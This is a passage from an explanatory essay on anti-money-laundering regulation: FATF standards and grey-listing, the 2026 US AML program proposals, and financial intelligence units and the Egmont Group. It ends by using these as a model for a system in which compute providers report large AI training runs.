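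Cheaper reporting can also lead banks to report everything. Suppose software cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $10. Once the bank has examined a payment, any fine above $7,400 now makes it file a report even when nothing looks suspicious. Examining and reporting every payment costs $60 per payment and saves the bank from a fine once in 200 payments, so the bank starts examining payments only when the fine passes $12,000. Any fine large enough to make the bank examine payments therefore also makes it report all of them. Takáts's remedy was to charge banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. This matters more now that FinCEN encourages banks to try generative AI in their compliance work. Software that detects laundering more accurately would widen the range of fines that lead banks to examine payments but report only the suspicious ones,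 while software that only writes reports faster would narrow it.

Some evidence suggests that this happened in the United States. Deposit-taking institutions' annual filings rose by about 20,000 each year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 each year between 2001 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN, as quoted by Takáts, worried that institutions were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as a shift of investigators to terrorism, and two national trends are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

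A study of Italian banks better isolates the effect of pressure. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data to compare how reporting changed after on-site inspections with how it changed at banks that were not inspected. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

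This is evidence against the idea that extra pressure always produces useless reports. It is consistent with the model, in which a stronger incentive helps a bank that has been doing too little and worsens reporting only past a certain point. The Italian banks may have been below that point. Economists still take the danger of excessive reporting seriously, and dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) call it a crucial shortcoming that any anti-money-laundering system has to address.

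The model probably exaggerates how much information extra reports destroy, because a report in the model is only a yes or no. A real report includes an explanation, so an investigator can often tell a strong suspicion from a formality, though a person or program has to read it first. A weak report may also become useful later if a second bank reports the same person.

### The US proposals of April and July 2026

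US regulators now want to put less pressure on banks over small failures. FinCEN and three federal bank regulators proposed new rules for AML programs in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed on July 7. Campbell reported that the Federal Reserve would emphasize "systemic" flaws over "isolated" shortcomings (*Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation*, 2026).

FinCEN would separate the design of a bank's program from how the bank carries it out. To establish a program, a bank must assess its risks, write policies that fit them, train its staff, arrange independent tests and put a person in the United States in charge. Once a bank has done this, regulators could take enforcement or other significant action under the program rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to implement the program. They would keep all their present powers over a bank that has not established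 one.

An analyst who wrongly dismissed the car wash alert would have made an isolated mistake. If the bank's software had checked no transfers abroad for a year, the failure would probably be systemic. FinCEN gives similar examples, including monitoring systems that miss large volumes of transactions and banks that consistently ignore warnings about their own programs.

Under the proposal, examiners also should not substitute their own "subjective judgment" for the bank's. They would check whether the bank had a reasonable way of assessing risk and whether it had allocated its staff and money according to its own assessment. A bank can control both in advance, but not whether a particular customer turns out to be a drug dealer.

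A bank could set itself an easy standard and then meet it. FinCEN says that "paper programs" would not qualify. For example, a program is not reasonably designed if the bank's own tests show that a new type of customer is high risk but the bank keeps treating them as low risk.

The financial industry broadly supports this direction. SIFMA's *Comment on AML Program Modernization* (2026), from a trade group for securities firms, argues that without clear expectations, firms will continue "check-the-box compliance" that takes resources away from higher risks. ICBA's *Comment Letter* (2026), on behalf of community banks, asks FinCEN to state that an effective program need not be perfect.

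Lawyers differ on how much the proposal would change. Gutierrez (2026), in *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*, calls it the most significant overhaul of these obligations in years. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) notes that FinCEN's director had already promised in 2014 to pursue "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". Writing the policy into a rule would still give banks something firmer to rely on than a director's speech.

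The main objection is that the threshold could protect banks that deserve punishment. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, argues in its comment to FinCEN that without a clearer definition the threshold could create an enforcement gap in the cases that matter most (FDD, 2026). In terrorist financing, for example, one missed customer can do enormous harm. A single grave failure might count as "significant" even if it was not systemic. But FinCEN explains both "significant" and "systemic" as a failure to implement the program "in all material respects", and Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal does not define that phrase. Examiners and banks could end up arguing about which failures are material instead of how much compliance is enough.

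A second dispute concerns FinCEN's role. The bank regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice and consider its views before taking significant action under powers it has delegated to them. This could make decisions more consistent across agencies. FDD doubts that FinCEN has the capacity to do this and thinks it should hire people before the rule changes. CSBS, the organization of state bank regulators, supports judging design and implementation separately but wants the consultation to be optional so that it does not slow examinations.

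In Takáts's model, the proposals would amount to a lower expected penalty for a missed case. That would make reports more informative if penalties are now high enough to cause defensive reporting, but otherwise it would make banks less diligent. The proposals resemble a remedy that Takáts suggested, a period free of fines for banks that report well. But they limit only actions based on the program rule. Banks would still have a separate duty to report suspicious transactions, and criminal liability would not change, so a cautious compliance officer might keep filing doubtful reports.

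The proposals do not appear to have become final rules. Morrison Foerster still described the Federal Reserve's rule as a proposal on October 26, 2026. When FinCEN issued a separate proposal on customer due diligence on November 17, the FDIC, one of the bank regulators, welcomed it in similar terms, as a way to let banks concentrate on the greatest threats (FDIC 2026).

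## How non-binding FATF standards become law for private firms

The Chicago bank's duties come from American law, and American regulators can fine it for neglecting them. The FATF's 40 Recommendations describe much the same duties but aren't legally binding, so a government could ignore all 40 without breaking a treaty. Hardly any government does, for reasons that involve banks as much as diplomacy.

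### Rules that nobody ratified

Lawyers call the FATF Recommendations soft law, meaning rules that states publicly agree to follow without binding themselves legally. Government officials negotiate and adopt them at the FATF's plenary meetings, under a mandate which states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. States do not ratify the Recommendations as they usually would a treaty, which binds the states that consent to it and allows the other parties to complain of a breach.

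Some of what the FATF recommends is binding on states under other international law. The UN Security Council can require every UN member to freeze a listed terrorist's assets, and Recommendation 6 largely explains how to do it. The UN convention on organized crime requires its parties to criminalize money laundering. It also covers customer identification, but only in general terms, and the FATF supplied the detail. In 2005 the Security Council "strongly urged" all states to implement the Recommendations, which added political weight but created no legal duty.

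The FATF can change its standards quickly because they are not binding. When it rewrote Recommendation 1 in February 2025 to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers, it did not have to wait for dozens of parliaments to approve an amendment. The disadvantage is that a parliament sees the text only when its government proposes a matching law, and by then the content is largely settled.

### From Recommendation 10 to a clerk's form

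In 2016 FATF assessors rated the United States only "partially compliant" with Recommendation 10, on customer due diligence. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, a major reason was that American banks did not have to identify and verify the owners of their corporate customers.

The Treasury could act without a new law from Congress because the Bank Secrecy Act already let it set anti-money-laundering rules for banks. FinCEN issued a rule in May 2016 and gave firms two years to comply. Money Laundering News' *FATF Re-Rates United States as Largely Compliant with Beneficial Ownership Recommendation* (2024) explains that the rule required firms to collect ownership information when a company opened an account. In March 2020 the FATF raised the U.S. rating to "largely compliant". ABA Banking Journal's *FATF Upgrades Assessment of U.S. Regarding Beneficial Ownership Framework* (2020) notes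 that the FATF credited both the rule and the industry's compliance with it.

The federal bank regulators publish a joint manual for their examiners that is more specific than the rule. The bank then writes even more specific procedures for its clerks, with that manual in mind.

| Text | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation 10 | Identify the person who ultimately owns or controls a company | Nobody, legally |
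| Bank Secrecy Act | Follow the AML rules that the Treasury sets | Financial firms |
| FinCEN's 2016 rule | Name everyone with at least 25 percent, plus one person in charge | Banks and some other financial firms |
| The bank's manual (hypothetical) | Complete the ownership form, copy each owner's license, refer layered companies to compliance | The bank's staff |

The clerk who opened the car wash's account may never have heard of the FATF.

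The European Union used to pass AML directives, which each member state had to turn into its own law, so wording and strictness varied. In 2024 it adopted an AML Regulation, which will apply directly to firms in every member state from July 10, 2027. The Regulation also uses a 25 percent threshold for owners but allows the European Commission to lower it to as little as 15 percent for riskier kinds of company. At 15 percent, a bank would have to name the two sisters who each indirectly owned 20 percent of the car wash.

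The EU also created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt. From 2028 it will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms that operate across borders, while national supervisors will continue to oversee the rest. AMLA also drafts technical standards that detail the Regulation's requirements. In March 2026 it consulted on which information and documents firms should collect from customers, according to SFM's *AML/CFT Update*. The Commission is a member of the FATF, so it helps write the Recommendations, and it later proposes the EU laws that implement them.

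### How states review one another

Countries could easily leave a non-binding standard unimplemented. The FATF tries to prevent this mainly through mutual evaluations, which officials from other governments carry out with help from FATF staff. The FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for financial transparency, says these happen roughly every six years, but the last three evaluations of the United States were in 2006, 2016 and 2026. The fourth worldwide round ended in 2024 and preparations for the fifth began the same year, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FATF Completes Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations* (2024).

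The assessors first compare a country's laws with the 40 Recommendations and rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each. These ratings measure technical compliance, much of which a country can achieve by passing good statutes.

They then assess whether the system works, using eleven "immediate outcomes". These cover whether the country:

1. understands its risks and coordinates its policy,
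2. cooperates with other countries,
3. supervises banks and other financial firms,
4. supervises lawyers, estate agents and others outside finance,
5. stops criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts,
6. makes use of financial intelligence,
7. prosecutes money laundering,
8. recovers criminal assets,
9. prosecutes the financing of terrorism,
10. cuts off terrorists' funds, and
11. enforces sanctions against weapons proliferation.

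Assessors rate effectiveness on each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, cites FATF figures that put technical compliance at 76 percent of countries but effectiveness at only 21 percent. A government can copy another country's statute in a few months, but building a record of successful prosecutions requires investigators and courts and takes years.

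Assessors gather most of the evidence on effectiveness during a visit to the country, where they meet agencies, prosecutors and private firms. The government has to show with statistics and examples that its measures are effective, so a lack of evidence counts against the country. The assessors visited the United States from March 9 to 27, 2026.

The assessors' draft goes to the country for comment and then to the plenary, where members can dispute ratings before adopting the report by consensus. In June 2026 the plenary adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye (FATF 2026). Delegates may be lenient because they expect their own countries to be assessed later, but their banks deal with the assessed country's banks, which gives them a reason to be strict.

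A country with good ratings reports back in the ordinary way, while one with larger gaps enters enhanced follow-up, in which the FATF checks its progress more closely. Mexico, for example, had been in enhanced follow-up since its 2018 report when a May 2022 update recorded improvements in areas such as international cooperation, according to the International Bar Association's *Tracking FATF compliance in North America*. In the fifth round, a country also receives a list of Key Recommended Actions to complete within three years.

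The FATF considers listing only the countries with the worst results. In the fourth round, a country could be considered if it had low ratings on six of the eleven outcomes, or if it was partially compliant or non-compliant with 20 of the 40 Recommendations, though there were other triggers. It then normally had a year to improve before the FATF decided whether to list it. The thresholds for the current round differ in detail.

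The FATF can also examine a single subject between full evaluations. In October 2026 it decided on a targeted review of the jurisdictions that matter most for crypto, with the first results due in June 2027.

### The grey and black lists

Countries on the grey list, formally called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", have serious weaknesses and have promised, at a high political level, to carry out an action plan by set dates. Countries on the black list have more serious weaknesses, and the FATF calls on other states to protect themselves against the risks these countries pose. The FATF last updated both lists on October 30, 2026.

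| List | Who is on it | What the FATF asks of other states |
|---|---|---|
| Black list, with countermeasures | Iran and North Korea | Impose countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings |
| Black list, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Apply stricter customer checks |
| Grey list | 18 jurisdictions, including Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands and Vietnam | Take the listing into account when assessing risk |

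The October meeting removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list and added no countries. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had been on the list for four years and Ivory Coast for two.

The FATF put Monaco on its grey list in June 2024. Two years later it gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval, but assessors still had to visit before the FATF could close the action plan (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). The visit is to check that the reforms have been carried out.

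Vietnam has made less progress. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that the FATF had put the country on notice. *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒, adds that the deadlines for all ten items in Vietnam's plan had passed in May 2025, and that the FATF will consider its next step if it sees no real improvement by February 2027. Myanmar also has until February 2027 to avoid countermeasures.

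### How a listing hurts

Grey-listing harms a country through how banks and investors respond to it. The FATF fines nobody and does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to everyone from a grey-listed country.

Suppose an importer in Hanoi pays a supplier in dollars. The importer's bank needs a correspondent account, an account at another bank, often in New York, that gives it access to dollars. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FinCEN advises American institutions to consider the FATF's position when they review their policies. An earlier FinCEN notice, *Financial Action Task Force Identifies Jurisdictions*, connects the FATF's lists to American banks' binding duty to have controls that can detect laundering through foreign banks' correspondent accounts.

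The New York bank probably raises its risk rating for Vietnam and asks more questions about each payment. These checks cost money and delay the importer. If the Vietnamese bank's account brings in $60,000 a year and the extra checks cost $80,000, the New York bank has a commercial reason to close the account even if the Vietnamese bank has done nothing wrong. An investor may also see a commercial reason to avoid a factory that depends on such payments.

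EU law adds to the pressure by requiring European banks to apply stricter checks to dealings with countries on the EU's high-risk list. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes the Commission's mandate to list such countries outside the EU. The list largely follows the FATF's, but the two can differ. In 2024 the European Parliament blocked the removal of the United Arab Emirates from the EU list after the FATF had taken it off the grey list.

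The political scientist Julia Morse calls this process "unofficial market enforcement". In *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), she argues that the FATF's list leads foreign banks to restrict their lending and services, and that banks in the listed country, which feel the loss first, then press their government for reform. Her earlier article, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), tested part of this argument using the lists published between 2010 and 2015. Listed countries became significantly more likely to adopt laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standard, and she argues that market pressure was strongest on countries that competed for international capital.

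This is good evidence that listing gets laws passed but weaker evidence that it reduces crime, because passing a criminal statute is the kind of technical compliance that countries find relatively easy. The FATF also does not choose countries at random. Listed governments receive diplomatic pressure and technical help as well as worse terms from banks, and country-level statistics cannot fully separate these influences.

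Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated the financial cost of grey-listing in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and used machine learning to choose which of many economic variables to control for. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. In separate estimates for each type of inflow, they found falls of 3.0 percent of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9 percent for portfolio investment such as shares and bonds, and 3.6 percent for other flows, including bank loans.

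The headline figure of 7.6% of GDP means a loss of $7.6 billion for a country with a GDP of $100 billion. That seems very large, since many developing countries attract little more investment than that, relative to GDP, in an ordinary year. The controls can only account for differences recorded in the data. If investors were already leaving because of a corrupt government, and the same corruption led to the listing, the estimate could include some departures that the listing didn't cause. The effect also varies widely around the average, and results from developing countries cannot be used to predict what would happen to Germany or Japan.

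Payment records suggest a more modest effect. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used data from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages. They found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer cross-border payments, with no change in the number they sent. They found only limited evidence of an effect on trade. The two studies could both be right, because the number of payments doesn't measure their value. Still, it seems safer to conclude that listing hurts countries than to rely on any particular figure for how much.

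### The United States as the hard case

The FATF published its latest evaluation of the United States on December 1, 2026, rating the measures in force when its assessors visited in March. The fullest public account of the findings is *FATF US evaluation 2026* by Charles Pycraft, who writes about offshore finance. According to Pycraft (2026), the assessors called the American system "mature and highly capable". They rated its effectiveness high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes and found the country compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations. The strengths included financial intelligence, law enforcement, supervision of the financial sector, asset recovery and sanctions.

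The other two outcomes, supervision of firms outside finance and transparency of company ownership, received the lowest rating. Supervision was rated this low because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and businesses that set up companies and trusts still have no comprehensive AML duties. The assessors described "longstanding gaps" in both areas and judged that these created material deficiencies in the whole system.

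On ownership, the assessors mainly criticized the government register. The original law was meant to cover about 32 million companies. After FinCEN exempted domestic companies, first in March 2025 and permanently in August 2026, the assessors expected reports from about 11,667 foreign companies a year. They concluded that the United States "did not demonstrate" that such a narrow scope matched its risks. They accepted that investigators can find a company's real owner in a complex case, but thought scattered records and slow access made it hard to look for suspicious companies systematically.

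This looks worse beside the country's earlier record. FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the United States* (2016) also praised a "well developed and robust" framework but gave the country the lowest rating for effectiveness on company ownership. The United States entered enhanced follow-up, and FATF's *United States* (2024) was the seventh report in that process.

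In between, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which created the register. The Act lists compliance with international AML standards among its purposes, so the FATF's criticism had at least some influence. The FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) then raised the US rating on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership, from non-compliant to largely compliant. In 2026 the assessors lowered it to partially compliant. A decade of review had helped to produce the Act, but one administration removed most of its effect through regulation.

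The result puts the United States back in enhanced follow-up, with three years to complete its Key Recommended Actions. One of these would end the exemption for American owners. Enhanced follow-up is different from the grey list, which is formally called "increased monitoring". Anadolu Ajansı's *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor* (2026) mistakenly reported, in Turkish, that the FATF had put the country under "increased monitoring".

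The Treasury issued its own release on November 6, after the plenary had adopted the report but more than three weeks before outsiders could read it. As Pycraft describes it, the headline said that the FATF recognized the effectiveness of the American system. Nine good ratings out of eleven support that claim, but the headline omits the two failures. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same evaluation. The Treasury was partly following precedent, since the U.S. Justice Department gave its release on the 2016 result a similarly positive title, *Financial Action Task Force Report Recognizes U.S. Anti-Money Laundering*. But the Justice Department did go on to admit that the country had received the lowest possible rating on the misuse of companies.

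### What peer review can do to a powerful state

Before the result, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the FATF would ever grey-list the United States. On the ratings alone, it would not this time, because the US had two low outcomes and ten weak Recommendations, far below the fourth round's thresholds of six and 20.

Even much worse ratings might not get the United States listed. The FATF decides by consensus, so American officials would have to accept the decision or come under enough pressure not to block it. Other members have accepted grey-listing, but none of them issues a currency that the world's banks use as much as the dollar. The FATF listed Iceland in 2019, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and all three have since left the list.

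That matters because grey-listing works through banks' decisions. A New York bank can stop serving a bank in Hanoi with little effect on its income, but a Hanoi bank that stopped dealing with New York would mostly hurt itself. Any scheme to certify states' control of AI would face the same difficulty if the states that failed supplied everyone else's chips.

Peer review still has some uses against a powerful state. It gives domestic campaigners and members of Congress an official, detailed criticism to cite, as it did before the Corporate Transparency Act. Foreign banks can also protect themselves without waiting for a listing. For example, a bank in Frankfurt that reads about the American gaps can ask a Delaware company for better proof of its owners. The FATF also has stronger measures for a member that makes no progress, including a letter from the FATF president, a high-level visit, a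 public statement and, finally, suspension.

The FATF has suspended only one member, Russia, on February 24, 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The FATF said the war violated the principles of cooperation on which the organization depends; it did not cite a failed evaluation. Russia can no longer take part in the FATF's decisions, but it must still apply the standards and remains a member of the Eurasian Group, one of nine regional bodies in the FATF's network.

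Suspension is also much weaker than listing, because it carries no instruction for banks to treat Russian customers differently. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to black-list Russia. In February 2024 the FATF noted its concern about Russia's growing financial ties with North Korea and Iran, according to the U.S. Treasury (2024), but Russia was on neither list on October 30, 2026. The heaviest financial pressure on Russia has come from sanctions that governments imposed without needing the FATF's consensus.

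### A small club with rules for everyone

Most of the roughly 200 countries and territories that have committed to the standards are not members of the FATF, so they have no vote of their own when it changes a Recommendation or decides which jurisdictions to list.

None of the four jurisdictions that left the FATF's grey list in October 2026 is an FATF member, nor are Vietnam, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands or any of the three black-listed states. Critics see the FATF as a club of mostly rich countries that imposes its priorities on poorer ones. A country with few banks and little organized crime may have to spend scarce money on company registers and financial investigators because its banks would otherwise lose their correspondent accounts. It can legally refuse, but the consequences may be too severe for its consent to mean very much.

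The FATF faced a stronger form of this objection between 2000 and 2006, when it kept a list of "non-cooperative countries and territories" that at various times included 23 jurisdictions, none of them members. Rainer Hülsse's *Even Clubs Can't Do Without Legitimacy* (2008) argues that the FATF gave up the list because outsiders did not regard it as legitimate, even though it had succeeded in getting countries to change their laws. The FATF now bases its lists on evaluations that members also undergo.

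The core of the FATF's defense is that every country faces the same standards and assessment method, and that members judge one another as well as outsiders. Nearly all non-member countries belong to one of the nine regional bodies, which send delegations to FATF meetings and evaluate their own members. The FATF has also begun inviting a few of these countries to attend its plenaries as guests.

In October 2024 the FATF also changed which countries are most likely to face listing, deciding to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It will normally leave out countries that the United Nations classes as least developed, unless they pose a significant risk. This is probably the most useful concession for a poor country, because it reduces the chance of harm more directly than attending plenary meetings does.

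The defense is fairly convincing about the evaluations, because the FATF published two failing ratings for its most powerful member, but it is less convincing about their consequences. The low rating on company ownership brings the United States some embarrassment and at least seven follow-up reports. For a country whose banks depend on foreign correspondents, the same rating could contribute to losing them. Giving every country a vote would make the rules fairer, but it would not change which countries' banks can end these relationships without serious harm to themselves.

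## Financial intelligence units and the Egmont Group as a model for an AI reporting hub

Peer review and the threat of a listing push governments to make their banks report suspicions. Under FATF Recommendation 29, a national financial intelligence unit, such as FinCEN in the United States, is responsible for finding the useful reports among millions. FinCEN can use the Egmont Group, a network of these units that dates from 1995, to ask units abroad about the company that received the Chicago dealer's $47,000. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement by having compute providers (cloud companies and data-center operators that give others access to AI chips) report to national units, which would exchange information.

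### From report to investigation

Egmont members received 22.6 million reports of suspicious or unusual transactions in 2024, according to the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026). They also received 305 million cash reports and 852 million other reports that firms file whenever a transaction exceeds a fixed amount. Analysts cannot study all of these reports, so a unit usually has to choose which ones to examine.

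Suppose an analyst at FinCEN picks out the report on the car wash. She searches other banks' reports, company records and police files for the dealer, his company and the foreign recipient. She can also ask the dealer's bank for more documents. The international standard, which the Egmont Group (2025) reproduces in its charter, encourages units to use software to find links in this information but states that software cannot fully replace human judgment.

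This work on particular people and payments is called operational analysis. Units also do strategic analysis, in which they look for trends, such as a growing number of car washes that send cash takings to the same country.

The unit then decides whether to give its findings to the police or another agency. Under the standard, it should be selective so that investigators can concentrate on the cases that matter. The findings it shares are intelligence, not yet evidence for a court.

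### Where a unit sits in the government

Of the 139 units that answered an Egmont survey in 2025, 102 were administrative. An administrative unit usually belongs to a finance ministry, central bank or regulator, or is a separate agency, and it hands cases to the police. Banks may report more freely to a body that cannot arrest their customers, but the case has to wait for another agency to take it up. Another 18 units were part of law enforcement. They can start investigating at once and have ready access to police files, though a bank may hesitate to send a mere suspicion straight to the police. Only two were judicial units, which work under prosecutors or judges, and the remaining 17 were hybrids.

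Units also differ in their powers. Ninety-seven of the 139 could postpone or suspend a transaction, and 58 could freeze money or other assets. A unit without such powers may identify a suspicious transfer but be unable to stop it.

A unit of any type needs protection from the rest of the government because it holds confidential information about people who have not been charged with a crime. A minister might want to read an opponent's file or suppress a friend's. The chair of the Egmont Group has publicly responded to allegations that some units used their powers to restrict or coerce civil-society groups that criticized their governments.

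In November 2025 the Egmont Group made 18 requirements for independence binding on its members. A unit must decide for itself which cases to analyze and who receives the results. If it sits inside a larger agency, it must have separate computer servers and premises. Its head should be appointed on merit and removed only for poor performance or breach of duty. Existing members have until November 30, 2028 to comply with the new provisions, so most units probably don't meet all the requirements yet.

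An AI unit would need at least as much independence as a financial intelligence unit. If it belonged to the ministry that promotes the national AI industry, its staff would face pressure to overlook a report about the country's leading developer.

### What the Egmont Group is

The Egmont Group runs a secure messaging network for national financial intelligence units, sets rules for exchanging information and trains analysts. It does not conduct investigations or keep a central database of the units' reports. FinCEN, for example, keeps American reports in the United States, and foreign units have to ask it for information from them.

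The Egmont Group had 186 members in July 2026, after admitting units from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar and Rwanda, according to its *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026). Its members are agencies rather than states, so Taiwan, Kosovo and Palestine can take part. An AI network would benefit from the same flexibility, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Mainland China has no unit in the group, and an AI network with the same gap would lack one of the two countries that matter most.

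The Egmont Group's latest annual report still listed Russia's financial intelligence unit as a member, although the FATF had suspended Russia in 2023. The Egmont Group considered whether it needed new rules for geopolitical incidents and decided to keep its existing documents and emergency powers. It decides by consensus, but the chair can stop a single member from blocking a decision if the chair considers that member's objection addressed.

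Under the Egmont Group's binding *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), a unit that receives information may use it only for the purpose for which it was requested. The unit needs the sender's consent to give the information to the police or use it in court. The sender should normally agree, and if the request names the authorities that will receive the information, the requesting unit may assume consent unless the sender explicitly refuses.

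A unit cannot refuse to help merely because:

- the case also involves tax,
- its banks owe their customers secrecy,
- its own country is already investigating, unless helping would impede that investigation, or
- the requesting unit is of a different type, such as a police unit.

A financial intelligence unit can refuse a request if the other unit cannot protect the information or doesn't help in return. It can also withhold consent to onward use of the information where, for example, that use would be clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person or of its own state. It has to explain a refusal. The grounds for withholding consent give a reluctant government considerable discretion, and governments would probably invoke them more often in an AI network.

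### What happens to members that break the rules

The group can suspend or expel a member, and its best-known recent case concerned Colombia. In September 2024, President Gustavo Petro disclosed confidential information that Colombian officials had obtained through the group, according to ABC News' *Anti-money laundering group suspends Colombia after President Petro declassifies confidential report*. *Statement by the Chair of the Egmont Group on FIU Colombia* (Franków-Jaśkiewicz, 2024) announced that the heads of the member units had confirmed the suspension of Colombia's access to the secure network. It described this as an emergency measure and stressed that units must be free of political interference.

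Semana's *Colombia recuperó el acceso al intercambio de datos del Grupo Egmont* (2026) reports that Colombia regained access to the Egmont Group's data exchange in October 2026, after two years. The suspension protected other members' secrets, but those members also lost their usual secure channel to the financial intelligence unit of a major cocaine-producing country.

The Egmont Group reviewed two formal complaints in 2024–2025 and found the units concerned non-compliant with some requirements. The group did not name the units in its annual report and planned to monitor how they corrected the problems.

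### Following the dealer's money abroad

Suppose the company that received the dealer's $47,000 is in Cyprus. The Chicago bank noticed the deposits on March 1 and filed its report on March 31. On April 15 the FinCEN analyst sends a request to the Cypriot unit over the secure network. She describes the deposits, explains the link to Cyprus, asks who owns the company and where the money went, and names the American drug investigators who would receive the answer. The request has to be specific, so she could not ask for every Cypriot company that had received money from a car wash.

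The Principles encourage units to send at least an interim, partial or negative reply within 30 business days, or by about May 27 in this case. If the Cypriot unit answers in full by then, it can report what it learned from the local bank, which is that the dealer's cousin owns the company and that the money went on to Dubai within two days. FinCEN must then ask the unit in the United Arab Emirates, and a reply that takes another six weeks would arrive around July 8. By that point the tracing would have taken more than four months, although the money crossed both borders in less than a week.

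A request can move faster if the analyst marks it urgent and explains why. The 30-day target is for a first response, and a full answer can take longer. Prosecutors who want bank records that a court will accept usually have to make a separate request under a legal-assistance treaty, which often takes many months.

A real case from the Philippines followed similar steps. It won the group's annual award for 2024, so it probably went better than most. In March 2024 police raided a compound where trafficked workers were running romance and cryptocurrency scams, and the town's mayor came under suspicion. The Philippine unit went through banks' reports on her accounts. Cash and check deposits in them had risen from 3.5 million pesos in 2017 to about 573 million (roughly $10 million) in 2020. In its written explanations of its suspicions, one bank also linked her to the construction of the compound.

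The unit then used the secure network to ask about her business partners. One foreign unit reported that two of them had been convicted in a large money-laundering case. A European unit found assets worth about €2.6 million, and the Philippines asked through formal legal channels to have them seized. Philippine courts froze property worth about $86.9 million in all, most of it in the Philippines, and prosecutors brought 62 counts of money laundering. When the Egmont Group described the case, the Philippine unit was still waiting for answers from several foreign counterparts.

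The exchange helped, especially in identifying the partners, but the case started with a raid. Years of reported deposits were already available, and they became much more useful once investigators had a reason to look at the mayor.

Egmont Group members sent one another 22,625 requests in 2024, or about one for every thousand suspicious-transaction reports they received. They also volunteered information to foreign authorities 106,736 times. Unprompted sharing would be even more important for AI, because a unit cannot ask about a training run it does not know exists.

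### What a compute provider would report

An AI version could combine a fixed rule with judgment, as the banking rules do. Suppose a provider had to file a report whenever a customer booked more than 10^23 operations of computing within 90 days, a tenth of the level at which the draft treaty described earlier would prohibit a training run. The report would name the customer and its owners and give the chips' location, number and type, the dates, the estimated total computation, and the customer's stated purpose. The provider would file it at booking, because a prohibited model might already exist by the time the work was finished.

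About 13 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold after running continuously for 90 days. Many ordinary businesses use more computing power than this to run existing models, so most reports would be about lawful work. A higher threshold would reduce the number of reports but make it easier to split a forbidden run into parts too small to be reported.

Providers would also report suspicious activity below the threshold. For example, a customer might say it runs a chatbot for hospitals but insist on all its chips being in one tightly connected block, as a developer training a large model would. How reliably providers could recognize a forbidden job is a separate problem.

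The report could go to the country where the provider has its headquarters, where the customer is based or where the chips are. The country with the chips seems the best choice, because its government can inspect the building and order the operator to stop. But an American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia may keep that center's customer records in Seattle. Malaysia would need a legal right to those records, and the American unit should probably receive a copy of the report.

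| Information | National unit | Units abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and its owners | Receives it | Receive it if they give a reason |
| Chips, location, dates and total calculation | Receives it | Receive it |
| Stated purpose and grounds for suspicion | Receives them | Receive a summary |
| Code, training data and the model itself | Does not receive them | Do not receive them |
| Military work | Only staff with security clearance see it | Receive a combined total at most |

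The most common objection would be that reports could reveal trade secrets. A provider can leave its customer's code and data out of a report, but even the fact that a drug company has booked 5,000 chips may be valuable to a rival. One answer would be to adapt Egmont's rule on bank secrecy. A unit could not refuse a request merely because the information was commercially confidential, but the unit that received the information could not pass it to industry or use it for trade policy. Governments would have to trust one another to obey that rule, and Colombia's experience gives them reason to ask what would happen if a president ignored it.

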